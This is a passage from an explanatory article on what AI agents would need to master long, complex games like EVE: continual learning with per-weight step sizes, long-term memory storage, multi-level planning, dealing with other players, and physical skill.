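Here *g*<sub>i</sub> is the rate at which the error changes with the weight, and α<sub>i</sub> is the step size. If *g* is 2 for two weights with step sizes of 0.1 and 0.0001, the first changes by 0.2 and the second by only 0.0002. Most weights would have tiny step sizes, so a new example would change little of what the network had already learned. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' penalty has a similar effect, but it requires knowing when one task ends and the next begins. The second change is to keep adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training gradually uses up the variety the network started with.

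Javed says developers would have to train a model this way from the beginning, and he expects results to get worse before they get better. Nobody has yet shown that the approach works in a system as capable as today's language models.

**Long memory** is partly a language task, since models can write notes and summaries. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how far this can go in short games. Keeping the details is harder. Patel estimates that Llama 3, a language model from 2024, stores about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token of training text, but 320 kilobytes for each token in its current input. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy recollection and the input to working memory. At the rate Fu and colleagues measured, an hour of Atari with its full history took about 12 million tokens, which would fill 3.8 terabytes at 320 kilobytes each. A game of EVE can last for years. Newer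 models may need less storage per token, but an agent will still have to decide what to forget, and a written summary can't easily preserve the feel of steering a ship.

**Long-horizon planning** can also be done partly in language. A language model can easily write a plan for a trip to Paris. LeCun uses the same trip to illustrate planning at several levels. Getting to Paris requires getting to the airport, which requires going down to the street and taking a taxi. Each step depends on a prediction about the world, such as whether a taxi will come. LeCun presents this kind of planning as a long-term vision, and no JEPA model can do it yet. In EVE, a plan may also fail because a rival alliance has changed its mind.

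**Dealing with many other agents** depends on language the most of the six, because people negotiate, promise and lie in words. But a player also has to judge from other players' actions whether they will keep their promises. Sutton doubts that simulated practice can teach this, because no simulator can reproduce what goes on in the world's many other minds. Playing against real people could supply some of that experience, which is a good reason for DeepMind to move beyond the offline copy eventually.

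In games that need quick reactions, a model that reasons in words before each move may lose while it is still writing. The model could instead write a program to play the game, but that works only if it can specify in advance what the program should do.

Physical skill depends least on words. Sutton says a teacher can tell someone that the capital of France is Paris, but not which muscles to move to say the word. Javed adds that someone who copied the exact movements of Sutton's mouth would make a different sound, so each person has to find their own movements.
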